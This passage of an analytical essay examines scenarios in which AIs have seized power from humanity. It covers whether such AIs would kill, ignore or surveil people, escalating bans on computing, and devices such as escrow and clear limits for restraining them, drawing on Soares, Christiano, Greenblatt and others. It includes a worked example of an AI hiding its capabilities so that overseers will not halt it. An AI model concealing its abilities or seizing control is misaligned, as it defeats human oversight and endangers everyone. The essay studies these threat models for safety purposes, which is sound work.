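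Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If machines did most of the work, people would have less to spend unless governments redistributed the profits, and companies would have less reason to make what people wanted. Governments that taxed AI companies instead of workers would also have less need for educated and cooperative citizens. Some oil-rich states already depend less on their people in this way.

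Redistribution could keep people comfortable, but it would not restore their bargaining power. People who lived on state payments would have less to withhold from the state, which could threaten to cut off their income. They might become richer in absolute terms while losing their say in what the economy produced.

In Mohseni's model, all of this would appear as rising independence. If AIs tightened their control during the same years, people might blame resistance for a loss of leverage that automation had caused. The incumbents could make the next restriction easier to impose by waiting, without provoking anyone.

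The change might also divide people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that humans will compete first with teams of people and AI assistants, and only later with AIs working alone. Members of those teams could prosper while other workers lose their jobs, so they might see little reason to join a strike.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual catastrophe show society declining without meaningful opposition. These accounts include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. People who expected AI to make them powerless might organise long before it did, and their opposition could redirect the technology or start a serious conflict.

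The objection is strongest for the years before AIs hold power, when a strike could still stop a power station or a chip factory. Cotra points out that AIs might know how to run power plants but still depend on people if nobody had installed enough robots to do the physical work. A movement that kept people in those jobs would preserve their bargaining power as well as their wages. But it would have to succeed almost everywhere, because AIs that could move their work to another country would no longer depend on the organised workers.

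## Would far more capable AIs need to escalate at all?

People's bargaining power shrinks as AIs grow stronger, and strong enough AIs might never need to tighten control step by step. They might kill everyone, leave people alone because nothing people built could hurt them, or watch everyone so closely from the start that there was little left to tighten. Their choice would depend on the resources and risks each option involved, and on whether they cared at all if people lived.

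### Killing people might be easier than watching them

In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explained why he thought an indifferent AI would rather kill people than restrict them. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asked. Killing everyone would have to work only once, whereas monitoring would have to catch every attempt to build a second superintelligence, even as people did their best to subvert it.

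This argument applies even if people aren't very dangerous. Even if a human-built rival was almost certain to be defeated, the incumbents would lose some resources fighting it. If they would lose more that way than by killing everyone, AIs that gave human lives no weight would kill everyone.

Suppose the AIs value each year's output at 0.99 times the previous year's, so that losing some output every year is as bad as losing 100 times that amount once. If they ignored people, they would lose an average of one millionth of a year's output annually to human-built rivals, equivalent to losing 100 millionths once. Using guards to stop every rival would take a tenth as much, or 10 millionths in all. Killing everyone would take 1 millionth, once. All three amounts are trivial, but the AIs would lose the least by killing everyone.

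The order changes if the AIs have even a slight wish for people to live. Guarding people takes 9 millionths more resources than killing them, so AIs willing to give up more than that for human survival would guard them. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, made a similar objection in the comments on Soares's post. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. With so little to gain from killing people, even a very weak preference about them would determine what an AI did.

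Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied to arguments of this kind in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. If an AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors, it would lose about 0.45 billionths of the energy by leaving a gap to light the Earth. The same fraction of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he would not send a stranger $77 just because he could afford to.

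Yudkowsky is right that a low price matters only to someone who wants the thing. But Arnault does spend money on things he likes, and Christiano argued that an AI might like having people around, if only a little. Mohseni's model seemed to show that caring slightly about people would not be enough, but people in that example needed a fifth of all resources, while sparing the Earth would take less than a billionth.

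An AI that cared slightly about people might still fail to protect them. Soares thought that an AI which cared a little about something like humans might replace them with a version it preferred. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, pointed out that human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, even when these need few resources. AIs might likewise want people to survive but never arrange it.

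Incumbent AIs that had let people live would presumably have some regard or some use for them. If they only needed workers, they might keep adding restrictions until robots could do the work, and then kill everyone. Resistance could also lead them to kill everyone. In the example, suppose the AIs would pay up to 12 millionths of a year's output to keep people alive. They would guard people, because that costs only 9 millionths more than killing them. But if clever resistance raised the cost of guarding to 14 millionths, guarding would cost 13 millionths more than killing, and the AIs would kill them.

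### Ignoring people might be enough

AIs with far more computing power than anyone could assemble on Earth might not have to restrict people at all. Anything people built would be much weaker than the AIs' own systems, which could defeat it when it appeared. Those who hold this view argue that although people this weak would be easy to kill, killing them would be pointless because it wouldn't make the AIs any safer.

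Christiano thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it to well below one in a billion. AIs already in control might have more to fear from their own successors, which would start with better designs and more hardware than any human project.

In that case, control would never start to escalate. People would have no ban to evade, and the AIs would have no reason for alarm if they found a computer in someone's basement.

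The more reliably the side with more computing wins, the safer the incumbents would feel. Jones found in the board game Hex that a model's chance of winning roughly matched its share of the computing. If the same were true of a conflict, an AI with a trillionth of the incumbents' computing would win about once in a trillion attempts. But nobody has tested the rule at a ratio near that, and the players in Hex can't steal each other's computers. A small rival that found one flaw in the incumbents' software might be able to copy itself onto their machines and use that computing power against them.

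Cautious AIs in power might restrict people even if the true danger was negligible, because they could not be sure that it was. We can be confident that an army of a billion would beat a hundred soldiers because people have seen many battles. AIs would have no such record of fights between very unequal minds. They could run experiments, but only with rivals they had thought of building.

Far more capable AIs might also leave people alone at first and impose a ban later. If the AIs' own progress slowed, as it would near any physical limit on computing, people who were free to do research could gradually catch up. If the AIs imposed a ban then, people would already have built up something worth defending.

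### A guard for everyone

A reader of Soares's post disputed the claim that monitoring would be hard. AIs that could build robots and minds at will could give every person several superintelligent guards, who could also act as carers and run the local infrastructure. The reader thought the guards would need little energy compared with a human body, and even less compared with a trillionth of the AIs' resources. People could still be rich and use almost any machine, as long as the AIs built controls into the computers and robots and the guards stopped anything dangerous.

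In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a human government might watch everyone in a world where a small group could easily make something that destroys civilisation. In his example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to suspicious activity, and the officer can speak to the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculated that if this cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. For today's 8.2 billion people, the total would be about $1.15 trillion a year.

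A superintelligent guard would need much more computing than a camera tag. If each guard ran on a single H100, which draws up to 700 watts, one guard per person would use up to 5.7 trillion watts, or about 1.6 times the world's present electricity supply. Today's power stations could not run such a system, but it would use well under a trillionth of the power available to AIs that had captured the sun's full output.

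AIs between these extremes could save computing power as Bostrom's government does, by letting simple software do most of the watching. If one H100 were enough for every hundred people, the chips would use about 1.6 per cent of the world's current electricity. The AIs would then have enough power for total surveillance long before they left the Earth.

Far more capable AIs could impose complete monitoring in one step instead of tightening control gradually. Hiding chips would be pointless if a guard could see them, so frightened people could take no precaution that the AIs might mistake for a threat. A guard could also watch researchers write their programs, which would reduce false alarms.

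Making and distributing billions of devices would still take time, and people who saw it happening might decide to fight before it was finished. They would have less warning if the devices were already in place. Bostrom warned that building such a system creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if its builders never intend to use it that way. Human governments might install the cameras for their own purposes, and household robots might spread because people liked them, and AIs that took power later would inherit both.

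### Would gentle monitoring be coercion?

Coercion usually works through threats, which people obey to avoid punishment. A computer that simply blocked the training of a large model would threaten nobody. It would be more like a locked door, and people who never wanted to train such a model might forget the limit was there.

If guards could recognise a dangerous experiment, the AIs could also forbid only the few steps that would produce a rival, instead of a whole field of research. People might then have more freedom to do research than under a partial system, but no privacy while doing it.

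By other standards this is severe control. Davenport counts spying as a form of repression even when nobody is arrested. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that power is never used. His example is a slave with a kind master. On Pettit's view, gentle AI guards would dominate people as much as harsh ones, because only the AIs' own wishes would keep them gentle.

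A guard that can stop someone from training a model can also stop them from holding a meeting or leaving town. To deepen control later, the AIs would only need to change the guard's instructions, without building anything new or overcoming any resistance. But resistance would no longer be their reason for doing so. They might add restrictions because their own aims had changed, or they might never add any.

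### How long could the guards succeed?

People would have a very long time to find a gap, since the sun will last about another five billion years. To have an even chance of never failing in that time, the guards could have no more than about a one in 7 billion chance of failing each year. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a one in 1,400 chance of failing each year would be low enough.

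Guards can watch what people do but may not be able to tell what they are thinking. Sceptics of permanent monitoring imagine someone as gifted as Srinivasa Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian mathematician, working out in their head how to build an advanced AI. That person might pass the idea on in conversation, and somebody might eventually find a way to compute with something the guards did not recognise as a computer. People might also become more capable over the centuries, for example through genetic engineering.

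A single failure would not necessarily bring down the incumbents, though. The new AI would start with very little hardware, in a world full of machines owned by others. If the incumbents could defeat small rivals when they appeared, the guards would only have to stop a rival from growing, and an occasional lapse would do little harm. Having both defences would make it much safer to let people live than having either alone.

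AIs that treat people gently could stop because their own values change, even if people do nothing to provoke them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that AIs with a minimal regard for humanity would keep people alive and treat them decently if doing so took negligible resources and was completely safe. That regard would last indefinitely only if the AIs could also keep their own values, and those of their descendants, from drifting.

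### Violence while the AIs are weak

Christiano expected the danger from human opposition to be greatest while AIs were still weak. Weak AIs might threaten people to make them back down, and then have to carry out some of the threats. They might also have no way to ensure that people were harmless except by killing them. During a takeover, people could still attack the AIs' data centres, so the AIs would have an urgent reason to disable their human opponents. Once the AIs were secure, that reason would mostly disappear.

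In his 2025 notes, Greenblatt estimated how many people would die if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seized practically all power. He guessed that about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

Most of those deaths would have nothing to do with people's resistance. Greenblatt expected about 30 per cent of people to die, on average, because the AIs would build industry so fast that it ruined the Earth, perhaps by boiling the oceans. He thought the AIs could probably avoid this by delaying their expansion for less than a month, which would lose them less than a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that they would be slightly motivated to spare people and that this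 would be enough.

The struggle for power would account for most of the other deaths. If industry had not already caused extinction, Greenblatt expected the takeover to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. He thought weaker AIs would kill more people, because they would be less sure of winning without doing so. AIs that had won only partial control might also kill people to keep it. But AIs that needed human allies for a while would have a reason to kill fewer.

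One critic of these estimates replied that people would fight desperately rather than wait while the oceans boiled, and would either defeat the AIs early or convince them to exterminate everyone. Armies, hospitals and power grids can limit the harm from an attack for a long time, but when they fail, deaths rise suddenly. The critic therefore expected a catastrophe to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, and gave only an 8 per cent chance to outcomes in between.

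This is a serious objection to the idea that control would deepen slowly. If people fought hard early, the conflict might end before many rounds of restriction and resistance. But the critic's example is an attack that threatens everyone's life. A limit on computing clusters would give most people much less reason to risk death, and AIs that understood this could keep the early restrictions mild.

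Christiano thought that if humanity died after a takeover, fighting among the AIs would be the most likely reason. An AI that grew a few days faster than its competitors might gain a much larger share of everything, so each would have a reason to seize what people needed. Soares expected such fights to be short, because he thought one AI would quickly become strong enough to win outright. If several AIs stayed evenly matched, even very capable ones might keep treating people harshly, because the small disadvantage of treating them better can matter a lot in a close competition.

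### When resistance would make a difference

Human resistance can change how much the AIs monitor people only if monitoring uses neither too much nor too little of the AIs' output. Suppose the AIs expected to lose 0.2 per cent of their output each year to rivals built on home computers if people obeyed the ban, and 2 per cent if people resisted. Suppose also that watching every home would prevent the whole loss. Resistance would then lead the AIs to watch every home only if doing so used between 0.2 and 2 per cent of their output each year.

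| Yearly cost of watching every home | If people obey | If people resist |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the AIs' output | Homes unwatched | Homes unwatched |
| 1% | Homes unwatched | Homes watched |
| 0.1% | Homes watched | Homes watched |

If the AIs would lose 10 per cent by watching every home, they are better off accepting the risk, whatever people do. If they would lose only 0.1 per cent, they watch every home even if nobody has ever broken a rule. Resistance leads to more monitoring only when the AIs would lose more by monitoring than they expect to lose from obedient people, but less than they expect to lose from resisters.

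A gradual ratchet would therefore occur mainly in a middle range, where AIs are strong enough to restrict people but not to watch everything. They must also be unwilling to kill people, or unable to do it using few resources. In the table, this is the period when watching every home takes between 0.2 and 2 per cent of their output.

The same example shows why control might not loosen afterwards. Suppose people resist when watching homes costs 1 per cent, and the AIs install monitors. Ten years later people have stopped resisting, but the cost has fallen to 0.1 per cent, so the AIs keep the monitors. The AIs would have installed them by then even without resistance, so resistance only made them do it sooner, though to an observer this would look like a ratchet.

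AIs could be in the middle range for some activities and beyond it for others. They might be able to monitor large data centres completely almost at once, while monitoring homes and private conversations still took too many resources. Resistance would then affect only the places where monitoring was still too resource-intensive, and people who wanted to evade the ban would have a reason to move their work there.

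If AIs improved quickly, the middle range might be short. In Fearon's model with a slope of 1, humans' share of capacity fell only from 0.40 to 0.35 in five periods. If each period were a year and the AIs became overwhelmingly strong after five, they would have taken very little, through a few mild restrictions, before they could take the rest at once.

The middle range could last much longer if the AIs chose not to become superintelligent. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers the possibility that the first AIs with general human-level abilities would pause the development of superintelligence. They would already have large advantages over people, since they could think faster, copy themselves easily and combine what many copies had learned. But they would have reason to fear a superintelligent successor, which might threaten them as much as a human-built rival would.

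Such AIs might spend decades strong enough to enforce a ban but too weak to watch everyone. That would give a slow spiral of evasion and surveillance the most time to develop. However, the ban would be less one-sided because the AIs would also apply it to themselves. People would need some way to check that the AIs were keeping to it.

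## What could stop or reverse the tightening?

The American government ended Prohibition and eased its encryption rules because these policies were hurting people it had to listen to. Incumbent AIs might not have to listen to anyone, so something else would have to stop restrictions from provoking resistance that leads to more restrictions. The two sides could prove that they meant no harm, make inspections less intrusive, pay people for what they lost, or set binding limits on the AIs. If all of these failed, AIs that feared one another might still have reasons to protect people.

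### Proving peaceful intentions

A spiral continues when each side's precautions look hostile to the other. Promises do little to correct the impression, because a hostile party would make the same ones. Andrew Kydd, who had shown that even rational opponents can frighten each other, argued that a party can reassure the other side with a costly signal, an act that a hostile party would be unwilling to copy. He applied the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, whatever the West did. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks.

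People could send such a signal by handing over hidden chips. Suppose the AIs stop inspecting any group that does so, and freedom from inspection is worth 3 to every group. A peaceful but frightened group values its chips at 1, as insurance, so it gains 2 by giving them up. A hostile group that is building a rival AI values its chips at 8, so it would lose 5. Only peaceful groups hand over their chips, and the AIs can safely leave those groups alone. But if the hostile group also has spare chips that it values at only 1, it can surrender those instead and gain as much as a peaceful group.

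The AIs could let people control the power supply to some of their important data centres. An AI that intended to take everything from people would be giving them a way to fight back.

Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects Kydd predicted. But his result holds only if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why this condition may fail when one side is about to become much stronger. They ask how the United States could reassure rivals who feared that it would use powerful AI to destroy them, and who might attack first to prevent it. A restrained America would make sacrifices to avoid that attack, but an aggressive one would make greater sacrifices because it would also gain the chance to dominate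 its rivals later.

The same is true of AIs. Suppose avoiding an early fight is worth 2 to any AI, and an aggressive one expects to seize another 6 later. The restrained AI will spend up to 2 on a signal and the aggressive one up to 8, so spending resources doesn't show that an AI is restrained. The signal has to hurt only an AI that later breaks its word, as losing power to its data centres would.

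### Checks that find a forbidden project and little else

Even AIs that trusted most people would have to look for the few who were building a rival AI. They could do this with less surveillance if their detectors checked for simpler things.

Patell and Guest make a similar point about weapons. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to judge whether one has happened, and both its owner and the enemy have reasons to deceive it. A missile that switches itself off over a certain country only has to determine where it is. Likewise, software that looks for dangerous research has to interpret people's work, but a chip that can't link with more than fifteen others only has to count them. The chip wouldn't have to report anything unless somebody tampered with it, and its owner could write, encrypt and compute whatever else they liked.

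With chips like these, evasion by a few people would no longer lead to monitoring of everyone. The chips might also ease the escalation, because peaceful people would have less to fear from inspections and would hide less hardware.

The AIs would have to design the chips and replace the old ones, which people would have to give up. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible controls of this kind might take several years to develop, though advanced AIs could presumably work faster. It would be harder to show that nobody has a secret data centre full of uncontrolled chips. Patell and Guest think ruling this out might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Counting chips would also miss research on small machines.

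People would have much more trouble checking the AIs than the AIs would have checking people. Patell and Guest point out that a state may refuse to reveal how its AI works for fear of teaching its rivals to build one. Incumbent AIs would have a strong reason to refuse too, since an inspector who knew enough about an AI to verify its limits might also know enough to copy it. An inspection could also go out of date quickly. Developers can train an AI to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the model's weights can undo that training cheaply, so inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had changed the model since their last visit. Narrow checks could therefore make the AIs' inspections easier for people to accept long before such checks gave people any reason to trust the AIs.

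### Paying people for what they give up

People would have less reason to resist if the AIs paid them for their losses. Suppose a town gains 1 unit a year from its data centre, and the AIs offer it 1.2 units a year forever if it closes the centre. If the town values each year at 0.9 times the one before, the payments are worth 12 units in total and the data centre is worth 10, so the town should accept.

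But if the town expects the AIs to stop paying after five years, the payments are worth only about 4.9. They would have to last about 17 years to be worth as much as the data centre, and once the town had closed the data centre, it could do little to enforce them.

Mohseni's model gives the town good reason to worry. In it, AIs that care nothing for people and have strong bargaining power pay only enough to keep human workers and institutions useful to them, and they stop paying when they no longer need the help.

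The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live on income from what they own, under laws that humans and AIs both accept. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce those laws. Once people have lost their leverage, enforcement must come either from another AI, whose attitude to people then matters, or from some constraint built into the AIs themselves.

The AIs could avoid part of this problem by compensating people with things that cannot easily be taken back. If they gave people a cure for a disease and taught them how to make it, people would keep the benefit even if the AIs later broke every other promise. Medical knowledge would also be fairly safe for the AIs to share, since most of it would not help anyone build a rival.

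Even if compensation ended the resistance, it would not restore any bargaining power. People who felt well paid might give up one data centre after another without protest, and control could go on tightening, perhaps faster than before.

### Binding the AIs while people can still refuse

People would be safer if they secured the AIs' promises before giving up the means to enforce them. Mohseni models a period in which people can still halt the development of more capable AIs. Suppose halting leaves people with 4 units a year and the AIs with 6. Going ahead would produce 20, but the stronger AIs would keep 18 and leave people 2. People therefore halt, and both sides lose the extra 10. If the AIs could bind themselves beforehand to leave people 5, both sides would be better off going ahead.

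The AIs have a reason to bind themselves here only because people can say no. Mohseni therefore advises people to build ways of committing AIs while they still have this power, since the terms of any later commitment would reflect the AIs' greater strength. A ban on computing and research would probably come after people had lost this power, or would itself remove what was left of it, so limits on how far the ban could go would have to be in place before it began or very soon afterwards.

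People might miss the moment to halt an AI, because an AI that expects them to halt it once they learn how capable it is has a reason to appear less capable, even if it wishes them well. If continuing is worth 10 to the AI and tests expose the deception 30 per cent of the time, hiding its abilities has an expected benefit of 7, so it will hide them whenever the drawbacks of doing so are smaller than that. Mohseni recommends that people not decide when to halt an AI by its capability alone.

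Patell and Guest describe several ways that might hold a much stronger party to its promises, but they stress that all of them are speculative. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the stronger side forfeits if it breaks its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Incumbent AIs could likewise keep some of their chips among people. Because people might use the chips to train a rival, the AIs would probably agree only to an arrangement that let people destroy the chips but not run anything on them.

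The penalty has to exceed what the AIs could gain by breaking the promise. If seizing everything people have is worth 6 to them, the threat of losing chips worth 7 is enough to deter them. But if the AIs grow until they could gain 60, or can replace the chips in a week, the same threat will not deter them. Patell and Guest suggest that the amount in escrow could rise as the economy grows. A strong enough party might also take back the escrow by force, but it would have to succeed in two attacks at once.

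Another device is an active shield, a weapon that works only in defence. The AIs could build enforcement robots that could enter a building only after a chip inside it reported tampering. People would need to know that the AIs could not fake the report and that the AIs had no robots without this restriction.

A third device would automatically damage or lock the stronger side's own systems if it broke its word. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked partly like this. If a member complained of serious violations, United Nations sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A similar rule for inspections could make the AIs' powers expire every few years unless both sides renewed them. That would directly counter the last part of the ratchet, because control would loosen by default when nobody could show a need for it. But false evidence could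 also trigger an automatic rule. Someone could fake a violation by the AIs to cripple their systems, or the AIs could fake a hidden project just before their powers ran out to justify renewing them.

All these devices bind only the systems that contain them. AIs could build successors without them, or their own goals could change. Patell and Guest consider making each AI refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely hard and warn that it could make badly chosen rules permanent. Incumbents that mastered the technique could use it to make the ban permanent.

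Patell and Guest are most hopeful about cases where rivals doubt that America will ever have such overwhelming power, or expect to catch up later. A little reassurance may then be enough, and it needs to last only until the balance changes. People under incumbent AIs would have no doubt about the AIs' power, and the ban would exist to stop them from catching up. Their situation would be close to the hardest case Patell and Guest consider, in which they think a credible promise would take great political effort and technical breakthroughs. Advanced AIs might at least supply the breakthroughs.

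### Would other AIs hold the line?

If people could not enforce a limit themselves, AIs that distrusted one another might enforce it for them. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied groups in which nobody can make a binding promise and any members with enough combined power can remove the rest. They found that such a group may spare a weak member because removing it would expose another member to removal next.

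Suppose two AIs have strengths of 5 and 4, and people have a strength of 3. Any two of the three can remove the third. If the AIs joined forces to remove people, the stronger AI could then remove the weaker one. The weaker AI can foresee this, so it refuses. People would likewise refuse to help either AI remove the other, because the remaining AI could then remove them. All three therefore survive, although none of them cares about the others.

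In this example, the weaker AI also has a reason to oppose a severe limit on people's computing power. If people's strength fell below 1, the stronger AI could defeat the weaker AI and people combined.

But the protection is fragile. If both AIs had a strength of 5, they could safely remove people, since neither could then defeat the other. The stronger AI could make them equal by giving up some of its strength, and members of such groups sometimes have a reason to weaken themselves so that others will accept them as allies. The two AIs could also divide the chips they took from people in a way that left them equal. And short-sighted AIs might join an attack without considering who would be next.

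More AIs would not necessarily make people safer. Suppose three AIs have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and people have a strength of 0.5. The AIs can remove people without endangering themselves, because the third AI now keeps the balance that people kept before.

Binding promises would remove the protection altogether. In the first example, the weaker AI would agree to remove people if the stronger one could guarantee not to turn on it. Advanced AIs might be able to guarantee this, and the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions that they might also bargain over the values of a successor they train together. If two AIs merged into one successor, they would no longer need anyone to prevent conflict between them. Technology that could make AIs' promises to people believable might therefore also make people unnecessary as a counterweight.

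Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at Epoch AI, gives a different reason for AIs to restrain one another. He expects AIs to grow rich by trading, and to want secure property rules so that other AIs cannot rob them. Stealing from humans would weaken those rules. He argues that countries with good institutions do not confiscate the savings of everyone over eighty, partly because younger people would wonder whether they would be next. Just as people age, AIs will fall behind newer models, so they may want those who can no longer compete to keep what they own.

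But young people expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI expects to become human. AIs could protect the property of every AI, however obsolete, and still take whatever they wanted from people. If everyone understood that this protection covered only AIs, an ageing AI would learn nothing about its own future from a new restriction on humans.

Human societies have long kept lines like this. In 1201 King John confirmed a charter that let England's small Jewish community own property and move freely about the kingdom. Edward I broke it in 1290 by expelling the Jews. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, argue that the charter failed because it benefited only this group, so nobody else had a reason to defend it. Magna Carta, which protected more powerful subjects, survived. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* finds that constitutional democracy in the United States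 could sustain itself by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery, and did so again after the Civil War, but only for white men.

The American case also gives Barnett some support, because quarrels over slavery repeatedly threatened to break up the country. AIs that disagreed about how to treat people might likewise struggle to keep a stable line between themselves and humans. An AI that employed many people, for instance, could lose a great deal if another AI confiscated their machines.

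Even if Barnett is right, property rules might do little to stop the original ban. Governments forbid people to own nuclear weapons without making them fear for their homes. AIs could forbid rival AI while respecting people's homes, savings and shares. Barnett's argument is stronger against the later steps, such as seizing ordinary computers without payment, because these look more like theft.

AIs that police one another must also be able to keep doing it. In Mohseni's model of competing AIs, generous AIs leave people a share of their resources, while selfish AIs keep everything and so grow faster. Suppose the generous AIs give up 20 per cent of their resources. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and take 80 per cent of what they have, a selfish AI loses 40 per cent on average, which removes its advantage. But if the monitors come from the same population, selfish monitors will not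 report other selfish AIs. Once half of all AIs are selfish, monitors catch only a quarter of the selfish ones, and the average loss falls to 20 per cent. Beyond that point the selfish AIs take over. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, but under incumbent AIs it is hard to see who besides people could do this.

### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

People could try to enforce limits on the AIs by resisting together whenever the AIs broke those limits. Leeson and Suarez explain why rulers' promises usually need this kind of support. A trader who cheats loses customers, but most subjects cannot leave their ruler, so their main substitute for leaving is the threat of a joint revolt. People would be in the same position if no rival AI would take them in. Each group will join a revolt only if it expects enough others to join, and the groups may not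 agree that the ruler has done anything wrong.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the defence of rights as a coordination problem of this kind. Citizens differ in their interests and situations, so they are unlikely to settle on a common limit without help. A constitution can supply one, and officials then respect it out of self-interest.

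The wording of a limit on the AIs can strongly affect whether people enforce it. Suppose ten groups could force the AIs to back down if at least seven resisted together, and each group judges independently whether the AIs have broken the rule. If the rule is that inspections must be "reasonable", each group might have a 60 per cent chance of considering a particular raid a violation. The chance that at least seven do is about 38 per cent, and a group that knew this would hesitate to act even if it was sure the AIs had broken the rule. If the rule is that no inspector may enter a home, and each group has a 95 per cent chance of recognising a violation, the chance that at least seven do is 99.9 per cent.

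A clear rule would also help the AIs avoid setting off a revolt by accident, because they would know which actions would cause one.

The stronger side must also prefer keeping the rule to fighting over it. King John accepted Magna Carta under pressure in 1215 and rejected its limits within 90 days, though later versions of the charter lasted. Leeson and Suarez argue that a ruler forced to give up too much will prefer to risk a revolt. AIs would probably risk a revolt rather than accept a limit that let people build a rival, but they might accept a limit that kept inspectors out of homes.

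People would still need someone to announce when the AIs had broken the rule. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue that ordinary people can punish wrongdoing together without a central enforcer if an institution tells them what is punishable and its rules are clear, stable, open and general. A council of human judges might do this for an AI ban. The AIs could undermine the council by controlling the evidence the judges saw, or by favouring some groups until they no longer shared the others' complaints.

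*The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* draws on history to suggest that rulers hold back because they need administrators to carry out their policies. Constitutional rules often have no effect, and the paper questions whether public agreement is what restrains rulers. If the paper is right, people's agreement would matter much less than the loyalties of whoever ran the inspections, and incumbent AIs could give that work to copies of themselves.

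Agreement among people would also not solve the problem of small losses. In Fearon's model, even a united humanity accepts each small restriction, because none is worth a war. A yes-or-no limit, such as a ban on searching homes, is easier to defend than a numerical one, such as a cap of sixteen chips, which the AIs could lower to fifteen. But people would have to be willing to fight over the first search of a home, even though it would hurt hardly anyone.
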